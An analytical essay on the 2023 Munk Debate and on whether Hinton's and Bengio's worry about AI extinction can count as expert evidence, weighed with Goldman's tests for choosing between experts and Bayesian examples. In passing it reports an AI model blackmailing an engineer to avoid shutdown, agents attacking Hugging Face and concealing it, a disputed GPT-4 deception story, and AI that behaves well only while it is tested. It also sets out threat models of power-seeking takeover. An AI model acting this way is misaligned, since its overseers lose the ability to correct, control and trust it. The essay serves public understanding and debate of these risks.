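# Is worry about extinction from AI a fringe view? Hinton, Bengio and LeCun at the 2023 Munk Debate

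## The 2023 debate and the dispute over who is worried

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Computer scientists, including some of the most prominent in the field, disagree about how likely this is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and is used in nearly all current AI. By the middle of 2023, Hinton and Bengio were saying publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun was publicly calling the idea absurd.

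Of the three, only Bengio and LeCun took part in the debate, held in Toronto on 22 June 2023 by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. Bengio spoke for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun spoke against it. One argument on Bengio's side of the dispute is that nobody can dismiss the worried experts as a fringe, because they include two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio. This is an appeal to expert opinion, an argument that a claim deserves belief, or at least attention, because qualified people hold it. Whether it works depends on what "fringe" means and on whether anybody in the debate was calling the worried experts a fringe.

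### The motion, the speakers and the vote

Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. His partner, Max Tegmark, was a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. His partner, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, studies AI and complex systems and has written a popular book on the limits of AI.

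The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters before the debate, and the Canadian outlet The Hub published the conversations. He told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set "a high bar". A risk counted as existential if it could end human civilization or permanently throw it off course. This resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. In one scenario Tegmark described to Griffiths, companies, armies and governments hand over their decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to those that don't. That could meet this definition even if nobody died. Mitchell, in her own interview, understood existential risk much more narrowly, as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity".

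The motion also left open how probable a threat must be to count. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Tegmark argued on stage only that the risk "is not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". Both statements can be true, but the estimates reported from the debate were far apart. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that Tegmark put the existential risk ("x-risk") above 10%, while LeCun considered it about as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. If both figures are right, the two men's estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million. Mitchell declined to give a number.

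The motion also set no date, but Steven Byrnes complained in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that all four speakers kept drifting into arguments about timing. By his account, Tegmark and Bengio thought that superhuman AI, which outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, might arrive in 5 to 20 years. LeCun gave the same range for human-level AI, though he expected it to come from a different kind of system than the chatbots of 2023. Mitchell expected nothing dangerous in the foreseeable future, but did not say how long that was. LeCun's view on timing was therefore closer to his opponents' than to that of Mitchell, who argued against the motion with him.

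Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. At the start, the audience voted 67% for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers emailed ballots and eventually posted a count of 64% to 36%. Von Wendt had first reported 61%, and a reader supplied the corrected figure in the comments. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' page, records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog account, reports a four-point swing.

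Little follows from a three-point swing. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people returned the ballot, and the people who returned it may not resemble those who voted in the hall. If 60% of the motion's supporters and between 68% and 69% of its opponents returned one, the result would be 64 to 36 even if nobody had changed sides. Munk Debates (2023) announced in a note of 28 June that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net movement. The count would look the same if 20% of the room had gone one way and 17% the other. Von Wendt counted only the raised hands visible behind the stage in the recording and got something near a tie, which would mean a much bigger shift. The safest reading is that a clear majority of a self-selected audience supported the motion beforehand and that a majority of those who voted later did too.

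### How expert opinion became the issue

The dispute over which experts were worried was about three months old by the time of the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the listing for the Toronto event, credited Tegmark and Elon Musk with leading the effort and said that more than a thousand scientists supported it. The same listing introduced Bengio by the prize he had won "with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun", so the organisers were selling tickets partly on the speakers' standing.

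Hinton left Google in May to speak openly about the dangers of advanced AI, according to jai's video script on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said of those dangers that "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem." Later that month Bengio published an essay on how "rogue" AI systems might arise, meaning autonomous systems whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. Both men had recently changed their minds, largely because the newest language models had turned out to be so capable.

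On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who ran two of the companies building the technology. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have sincerely signed it. Three weeks later, Tegmark told Griffiths that the signatories were "a who's who in AI" and that their support made him more hopeful, because so many researchers had previously been flippant about the danger.

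LeCun signed neither document. In June, days before the debate, he told the BBC at a Meta event in Paris that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous". Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, contrasted the remark with statements by the other two laureates. Hinton had told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Bengio had said that existing systems were nowhere near posing such a risk but that there was "too much uncertainty" about where the technology would be in a few years. LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day surpass human intelligence, but he thought it would take years, perhaps decades, and that people would not build a system they found to be unsafe.

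In that interview, LeCun criticized an idea and said nothing about the competence of the people who held it. He didn't question Hinton's competence either when Griffiths asked what it would take for him to share the concern of Hinton, his "fellow Turing Award winner". LeCun called Hinton an old friend and said he had gone through "some sort of epiphany" about how near human-level AI was. He said he disagreed with Hinton on this, as he had on other things. He added that he also disagreed with his friend Bengio, but thought Bengio was "more concerned about more immediate threats" than an intelligent system taking over the world.

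LeCun's description of Bengio doesn't fit what Bengio told Griffiths for the same series. Bengio started with misuse and said that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, but he also named loss of control as a danger. He explained how a machine pursuing almost any goal could come to seek its own survival and then control over the people around it. By Bengio's own account, two of the three laureates were worried about a takeover by machines, rather than the one that LeCun's description implied.

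### What the speakers said about experts on stage

The written accounts of the debate give little detail about this exchange, and most come from people who favoured the motion. Von Wendt describes himself as "heavily biased", and Byrnes says which side he was on. Neither reports that LeCun or anyone else used the word "fringe", or says who cited the two worried laureates, so the exact wording remains unconfirmed. "Fringe" is best read as a paraphrase of an attitude that the worried side believed it was facing, not as a quotation from LeCun.

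Von Wendt writes that Mitchell was dismissive towards people like Bengio and Hinton, and that she called their concerns "ungrounded speculations" and even "dangerous". *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her making a similar but less personal remark, that one can admire recent progress without going on to "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". That quotation is about a forecast and names no scientist. Mitchell probably meant that the worried experts had no evidence, which is a serious charge but different from saying that they don't count as experts.

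Tegmark is the most likely person to have appealed to the laureates' authority. A commenter on von Wendt's post, who thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, accused Tegmark of "appeal to authority" and of shifting the burden of proof. A single comment that doesn't quote him is weak evidence, but it fits the way he talked about the May statement in his interview that day, when he named Hinton and Bengio and then the heads of the companies.

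Bengio cited LeCun in support of his own side, at least on whether AI smarter than people was coming. He told Griffiths that "many experts", including LeCun and Hinton, thought it could come within a few years. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, he also remarked on stage that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem and must therefore believe there was a problem to solve. LeCun had said in his interview that the question of designing AI for safety occupied his mind, but that he had a solution and so was "not worried".

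Bengio also cited a figure of 10 to 50% in the debate. Within days, von Wendt, a sympathetic listener, had listed it as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to correct him. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from an informal show of hands at a workshop among researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains systems by reward), most of whom had little or no exposure to work on AI safety.

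### Three meanings of "fringe"

Other people were arguing about the word "fringe". *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people can no longer object that the danger is "a fringe idea that actual AI experts don't take seriously". It then makes the stronger claim that uncertainty combined with a decent chance of extreme danger "appears to be the dominant perspective among experts". The names of a few famous scientists support the first claim much better than the second.

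Calling worry about extinction from AI "fringe" can mean that no leading AI scientist shares it. Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples, and both had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk before the Toronto debate. Nothing in LeCun's recorded remarks suggests that he believed the claim, since he spoke of both men as colleagues who had reached the wrong conclusion.

Somebody who calls the worry fringe may instead mean that only a small minority of AI researchers is worried. The views of two laureates, Hinton and Bengio, are very weak evidence about that, because the field has many thousands of members and its most famous ones are not a random sample. Most of their colleagues could still be unworried, and only surveys could show whether they are. Bengio's workshop would not help, because he had asked the room about the arrival of superhuman AI, not about its dangers.

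Another claim is that the worry is mistaken, whoever holds it. "Preposterously ridiculous" and Mitchell's complaint about speculation are both versions of this claim. Prizes are relevant to it only indirectly, to the extent that a distinguished record in deep learning makes someone a good judge of what machines more capable than any yet built would do. LeCun, who has the same prize as Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, thinks they have judged this badly.

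## What the concern of Hinton and Bengio can show

LeCun's dissent doesn't make the other two laureates irrelevant, but it limits what an appeal to them can establish. In its most defensible form, the argument has a modest conclusion:

1. Suppose that people who understand a technology well are sincerely worried about it and give reasons. Unless something else explains their worry better than those reasons do, outsiders should not dismiss it unexamined.
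2. Hinton and Bengio understand deep learning about as well as anyone.
3. Both sincerely think that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and both have given reasons.
4. Neither self-interest nor deference to other people explains their worry better than those reasons do.
5. Outsiders therefore should not dismiss the worry unexamined.

Hardly anyone doubts that Hinton and Bengio know their field or mean what they say. A critic would have to show that knowing how neural networks learn is a poor guide to what far more capable ones would do, or that the two men's worry comes from something other than the reasons they give.

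If the argument works, it refutes only the claim that no leading AI scientist is worried. It does not show how many are worried, and it bears only indirectly on whether they are right, because its conclusion is about which views deserve to be heard.

According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Tegmark said he was arguing only that the risk "is not zero percent". That claim holds as long as nobody can be certain that Hinton and Bengio are wrong. But few people would pause a field of research merely because a risk isn't zero. The case for a pause depends on the risk being much higher, and the fame of the people who are worried can't show that it is.

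### From two laureates to "most experts"

The May 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made a stronger claim, that concern was dominant among experts. Its evidence was the views of Hinton and Bengio and statements from the three leading AI companies. Some of the statements were mild. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had only urged care with very powerful technologies, and Anthropic had written that making advanced AI safe might be anything from very easy to impossible.

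The bigger problem is that the writer found these experts by looking for worried ones. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) is a similar list that includes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Such lists prove that worried experts exist, but someone could just as easily compile a list of unworried ones. LeCun made the opposite claim at about the same time, also without citing a count, when he said that "almost everyone" considers it eminently doable to make superhuman AI safe.

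If only 20% of AI researchers were worried and we drew three of them at random, at least two of the three would be worried about 10% of the time. If half of all researchers were worried, this would happen 50% of the time. Two worried laureates out of three would therefore be some evidence that worried researchers are not a very small minority, but only if the laureates were a random draw, which they are not.

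### Why the two men changed their minds

In April 2023 Bengio said that he probably wouldn't have signed the call for a pause a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. Around that time Hinton said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Ben's Bites' *A profile and interview of Geoffrey Hinton*).

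Bengio told The Hub that the advances that moved him came from more computing power and more data, and "were not even scientific advances". He thought the systems still lacked some ingredients, such as deliberate reasoning, but that researchers might find them within a few years. He also said he should have paid more attention earlier to the link between intelligence and power.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the danger, which makes it less likely that they are defending an old commitment, but it also means admitting that they were wrong before. If decades of work on neural networks didn't keep them from misjudging the danger before 2023, the same experience can't guarantee that they judge it correctly now, so their concern also has to be assessed by the reasons they give.

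Hinton set out his reasons for concern in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent, a system that acts on its own to complete tasks, must be able to set its own subgoals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Hinton argued, as Bengio had before the debate, that power and survival help with almost any goal, so a capable agent could seek both even if nobody designed it to. He added that many copies of one neural network can learn from different experiences and then share what they have learned, which people can't do. As evidence that the danger was no longer hypothetical, he cited a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

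Hinton gave a more specific scenario in September 2026, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and a moderately intelligent system concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart system would understand that the person didn't intend this, but Hinton worries that it might still take control because that would be an effective way to get the job done.

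Bengio puts more weight on the difficulty of specifying goals. At a Davos session in January 2026, covered in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he said that current systems can have goals "that we did not choose" and that experiments had already shown this. His remedy is a "scientist AI", which would learn to make honest predictions instead of imitating people. It could then estimate the risk of harm from another system's proposed action, and veto the action if that risk was too high.

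The argument for extinction requires both that training produces unwanted goals and that a system with such goals could defeat governments, companies and other AI systems. Knowledge of deep learning helps much more in judging the first claim than the second.

### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

Neither man has retreated from his position. In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 20% within 20 years, but he called such numbers "just gut feelings" and said there was no good way to estimate them. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton's figure was 10 to 20% in the coming decades. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

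Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had complained the month before that the figure was "not grounded on science". 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, also reports his remark that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. He is right, and Hinton had more or less conceded the point. The figure has also stayed between roughly 10 and 20% since 2023 while the technology has changed enormously, so it looks more like a way of saying the risk is serious than a measurement. But if nobody has a good way to estimate the risk, a confident estimate near zero isn't grounded in science either.

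Bengio has been more careful about numbers. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he named loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but the future "uncertain and debated", and he gave no probability of extinction. In October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could also have signed it.

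Hinton and Bengio continued their warnings in November. Kennedy (2026) interviewed Hinton in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, and CBS News quoted Bengio's warning in its headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments can still look for evidence about whether to trust Hinton and Bengio or LeCun. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

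He also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all experts on AI in the weaker sense, but a novice can't tell whether any of them is an expert on extinction in the strong sense.

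The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't assess the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. The Toronto audience watched such a debate, and its vote barely changed.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have nearly equal credentials. Hinton has won a Nobel Prize since the debate, and CBS News describes Bengio as the most cited living scientist, but LeCun shares the Turing Award that the argument relies on.

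Comparing the two sides' interests gives more reason to trust Hinton and Bengio, at least in 2023. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Hinton gave up a job at Google and called his own life's work dangerous. He has also questioned whether anyone should have created AI, in a remark that TechRadar used as a headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. LeCun worked for Meta, which was building AI, and Huang sells the chips that AI runs on.

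This advantage is smaller than it looks. Mitchell pointed out to The Hub that people like to believe their work is changing the world, and a scientist who warns that his invention could end humanity is also calling it extraordinarily important. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. That money gives him a reason to stay worried, though it can't explain why he became worried in 2023.

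Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only specialists can predict an eclipse, but anybody can check on the day whether they were right. A novice can't check predictions of extinction this way, so has to rely on related predictions. Huang did this when he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong", and he had at least one good example. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he later admitted to being wrong by about a factor of three.

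Hinton says that a few years ago, people thought rogue AI agents that talk to each other were science fiction. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hid what they had done. The attack supports the part of his argument about unwanted subgoals, but it doesn't show that such agents could take over the world.

These tests can't settle a dispute this close, but the interests and track records do give us some evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on this kind of comparison altogether, which seems too strong here.

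The philosophical literature on disagreement has a similar limit. It concerns "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence and equal skill at judging it. Some philosophers think that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions equal weight, while others think that whoever reasoned correctly may keep their opinion. The second view doesn't help a novice who can't tell who reasoned correctly. Even with equal weight, the result depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one peer puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a hundred million, roughly the gap between Tegmark and LeCun, the ordinary average is 5%. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 32,000.

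### A worked example of two against one

A head count tallies how many other experts agree, and probability theory shows how much evidence their agreement can add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a novice starts out 20% confident that the risk is serious, and that an expert will be worried with probability 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't.

Each worried expert then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 0.7/0.3, and each unworried expert multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The novice starts with odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With two worried experts and one unworried one, all independent, the calculation is:

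0.25 × (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.58

Odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of about 37%. This is the novice's confidence that the risk is serious, not the probability of extinction.

Now suppose that the two worried experts rely on one shared source of evidence, so that the second would have agreed with the first whether or not the risk was serious. Together they count as one expert, so the unworried expert cancels them out and the figure stays at 20%. Goldman calls such a second expert a "non-discriminating reflector". A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the shared belief is true than when it is false.

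Hinton and Bengio are probably in between. The same language models alarmed both of them within a few months, and Bengio repeated Hinton's point about machines sharing what they learn. But Goldman allows that someone who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees has added evidence, and Bengio had the expertise to find flaws. If he had an 80% chance of joining a worried Hinton when the risk was serious and a 60% chance when it wasn't, the probability of serious risk would be 25%.

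The same test applies to later endorsements. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that other AI pioneers in September 2026 backed a warning by Christiano, who had joined Anthropic, about extinction. Their support adds to his testimony only to the extent that they would have withheld it if the warning were mistaken.

The result also depends on how well experts can detect a serious risk. If an expert has a 55% chance of being worried when the risk is serious and a 45% chance when it isn't, two independent worried experts and one unworried one raise a 20% probability of serious risk to only about 23%. Someone who doubts that skill at building neural networks carries over to forecasting their effects should use numbers closer to these.

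### Which experts to count

One advantage of the 2018 laureates as a group is that neither side of the dispute selected them. The prize committee chose them for other reasons, before Hinton and Bengio became publicly worried. But the people who cite this group chose it knowing that two of its three members were worried, compared with two of the four debaters in Toronto.

The ratio changes again if the group includes all Turing Award winners. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award for work on reinforcement learning, has argued publicly that fears of AI are overblown. Counting him as a second unworried expert lowers the illustrative 37% back to 20%. But he is hard to classify, because he has also argued that AI may well succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He seems to agree with Hinton that machines could take over, and to disagree mainly about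 how bad that would be.

Counting Andrew Yao, who won the award in 2000, as a third worried expert would raise the figure back to 37%. But he has written about extreme AI risks with Hinton and Bengio, so his opinion may not be independent of theirs.

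## How LeCun and Mitchell answer

LeCun and Mitchell could grant that Hinton and Bengio deserve a hearing and still reject their view. LeCun gave several reasons for rejecting it, some about the people and some about the danger itself. Mitchell's reasons were mostly about evidence.

### Hinton's "epiphany"

LeCun attributed Hinton's worry to a change of mind about timing. He told The Hub that Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, then decided it might be 20, and only then started thinking about the consequences. LeCun said others had been thinking about those consequences for a long time and had reached a different opinion.

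Hinton describes his change of mind in much the same way. But by Byrnes's account, LeCun also expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, so timing can't explain their disagreement. If that forecast was reasonable, Hinton was right to revise his own and to start thinking about what would follow. The reply's remaining point is that Hinton was new to the question. Newcomers often miss answers that other people already have, but that matters here only if LeCun has the answers.

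Some of the people who had thought about the risk longest did not share LeCun's view. Tegmark told The Hub that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had predicted in 1951 that people would gradually lose control to machines. Bengio wrote in a comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that he had been reading a few papers on AI safety for about a decade but had only recently begun writing about it.

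LeCun's other remark, that Bengio worried more about nearer threats, was inaccurate. Bengio talked to The Hub about humans losing control of AI. He also said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because decades of warnings about climate change had achieved so little.

### Dominance and turbojets

LeCun's more serious reply is that Hinton and Bengio are wrong about the drives intelligent machines would have. He told The Hub that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies, but orangutans don't, and they have no desire to dominate. Even among humans, the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to lead. Engineers will decide what drives a machine has, he argues, so they can build it to be subservient.

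Bengio could accept all of this, because his argument that survival and control are useful subgoals doesn't depend on a love of power. An orangutan has few goals that controlling a continent would serve, but a system told to maximize a company's profits might have many. LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to people who expect machines to be ambitious the way humans are, but Bengio didn't argue that.

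LeCun also proposed a way to build safe AI, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the debate. In his "objective-driven AI", a set of objectives and safety constraints controls what the system does, and engineers could also hardwire emotions such as empathy. They would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a smarter one. He compared worrying about AI safety in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working design. If a safe design proved impossible, he said, people would stop, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

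Tegmark objected in his opening statement that gradual refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman AI. A jet engine that fails on a test stand doesn't try to stop anyone from repairing it, but an AI that understood it was being tested might behave well until it no longer had to. *Munk Debate on AI*, however, finds nothing reckless in LeCun's approach and suggests that working on safety step by step might be the most realistic way forward.

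Bengio retorted on stage that proposing a solution concedes that there is a problem. Byrnes thought this reflected a misunderstanding between the two sides, though not a major one. He compared the risk to fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires spreading through cities are not much of a problem, since fire codes and fire departments prevent them, but the fire chief has to treat the same possibility as extremely serious. In this comparison, LeCun was like the observer, estimating the risk that would remain after engineers had done their work, while Bengio and Tegmark were talking about the risk that made the work necessary. Wilberg, commenting on Byrnes's post, asked whether LeCun therefore agreed that an existential risk exists and only thought it less probable than other people did.

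He probably did, but the size of the remaining risk still matters. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI built with no thought for safety would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that LeCun's design had only a 1% chance of failing, and that if it failed there was only a 1% chance that people would go ahead anyway. The remaining risk would be:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

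That is one in 100,000, or 1,000 times the one in 100 million that Tegmark attached to LeCun's asteroid comparison. The estimate also requires a lot of confidence in a design that nobody had built. LeCun acknowledged to The Hub that "we don't know if it works."

Byrnes thought this was the main disagreement. He had studied LeCun's proposal and believed it would produce human-level AI systems that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. If he was right, LeCun's answer on misuse fails too. LeCun argued that good people will have more powerful AI than bad people because they are more numerous and better funded, just as social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. But good people can't defend themselves with powerful AI if nobody knows how to make it do what they want.

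### Counting the unworried

LeCun also says that the worried scientists are outnumbered. In October 2023 he published a Facebook post asking experts who didn't believe in extinction threats from AI to speak up, and he and Bengio argued about it online. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* summarizes Bengio's argument that progress would soon produce overly powerful systems, which bad actors could misuse or which could endanger people by trying to preserve themselves. LeCun answered that the doomsday threats were imaginary and that open-source collaboration would keep the technology under control.

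Other scientists had made similar claims about numbers. In June 2023 the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning said that a large, quiet majority of people in AI were busy building useful software and did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, passed this on to his readers in *Existential Risk?* (2023) and wrote that he couldn't see how AI could lead to extinction. But he acknowledged that the fear now had "buy-in from prominent scientists", and said that his regard for some of them obliged him to keep an open mind. On the modest version of the argument from Hinton and Bengio, outsiders should do the same.

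LeCun's call and Manning's majority both appeal to expert opinion. If citing Hinton and Bengio can't show that extinction is likely, citing a longer list of experts can't show that it is unlikely. The opinion of the whole field would be better evidence than that of two laureates, but LeCun had asked only one side to come forward, so the replies couldn't show what the field as a whole thought. A quiet majority is also hard to interpret, because some of its members may have examined the arguments and rejected them, while others may never have thought about them.

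The same kind of claim was still common in 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, whether the young researchers he met shared the fear of extinction. Jordan replied, "Not among researchers," and attributed the fear to young company employees, many of whom came from philosophy or the humanities. Jordan is as eminent as anyone on LeCun's side, but he was describing the people he meets, and his explanation doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio, who are neither young nor from the humanities.

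### The quarrel over lobbying

At the end of October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, Tegmark and LeCun turned to arguing about motives. Tegmark posted that the case for existential risk made by Turing, Hinton, Bengio, the heads of three AI companies and others could not be "refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". This was also an appeal to authority. LeCun replied that the company heads were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". He named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and accused them of trying to capture the regulation of their own industry. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

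DailyAI collected these posts and the replies. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton answered that his departure from Google did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". He also mocked the idea that good people would always have better AI than bad people, suggesting that we open-source nuclear weapons as well. Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture.

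LeCun's accusation against Hinton and Bengio was narrower than it sounded, because he told Hinton that they were helping the companies "inadvertently", thereby conceding that they meant what they said. VentureBeat reports that he thought some of the company heads were "genuinely worried" too, though he also thought they were wrong and had a superiority complex. He denied accusing anybody of lying, although he had shortly before praised Meta as one big company that was "not lying about AI existential risk".

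Companies can use a sincere warning to get rules that suit them. That is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is correct. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was giving away its models and stood to lose from restrictions on open-source AI. That month, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

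Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, was not a natural ally of Hinton's. When the same people argued again in November, he sided with LeCun in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* on whether neural networks understand anything. But he wrote that LeCun had no plausible argument on regulation and risk, "just a hope" that things would turn out well.

### Mitchell's demand for evidence

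Mitchell's best example of what she meant by speculation was a story about GPT-4. The New York Times had reported that the model hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and told The Hub that a person had guided the model throughout. That person typed everything in and suggested hiring a worker from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

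Mitchell had less support for her own forecast. Nobody has a tested model that gives the probability of extinction from AI, or one that shows it is negligible. Byrnes asked readers to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach Earth. The astronomers couldn't put a validated number on the danger, but calling it negligible would be absurd. He also thought nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, since deep learning had been an obscure field 30 years earlier.

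Mitchell argued that people had predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s and had been wrong. That record counts against anyone who is confident that superhuman AI is close. But experts have also underestimated progress. Tegmark told The Hub that only three years before the debate, most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Together, the two records support wide uncertainty about timing, which is not the position Mitchell was defending.

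Mitchell also attacked the idea of a machine that is smarter than people in every way but lacks the common sense to know that "fix climate change" doesn't mean "remove the humans". Byrnes answered that common sense includes knowing what people value and caring about it, and a clever sociopath has only the knowledge. Hinton's recent version of the climate scenario already allows for Mitchell's objection, since his really smart system fully understands the request.

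I would have expected more discussion of her point about resilience, but it got little on stage.

Mitchell argued that anyone trying to destroy humanity with AI would have to get through all the layers of protection that society's institutions and technologies provide. Her argument addresses whether an AI could defeat governments and companies. Knowledge of neural networks helps least with that question, and her work on complex systems may help more. But she spoke only in general terms and did not estimate how much protection the layers provide.

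Mitchell also said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as disinformation and bias. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said much the same before the British summit. As Byrnes pointed out, this argument depends on the risk being negligible. If the chance of extinction were above 10%, as he believed, nobody would call discussing it a distraction.

After her remark about scientists' belief in their own importance, Mitchell said that claiming your system could destroy humanity is "great marketing". LeCun has since called the same warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They can't both be right about the marketing, and neither remark explains why Hinton, who had left his company, would issue the warnings. Vanity could affect him, but it could equally affect LeCun, who expects his own line of research to lead to human-level AI.

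### LeCun's bet against language models

In June 2023, LeCun predicted that autoregressive large language models, which write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next, would disappear within five years and that more controllable systems that could reason and plan would replace them. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* listed this "audacious concrete prediction" among the best points of the debate.

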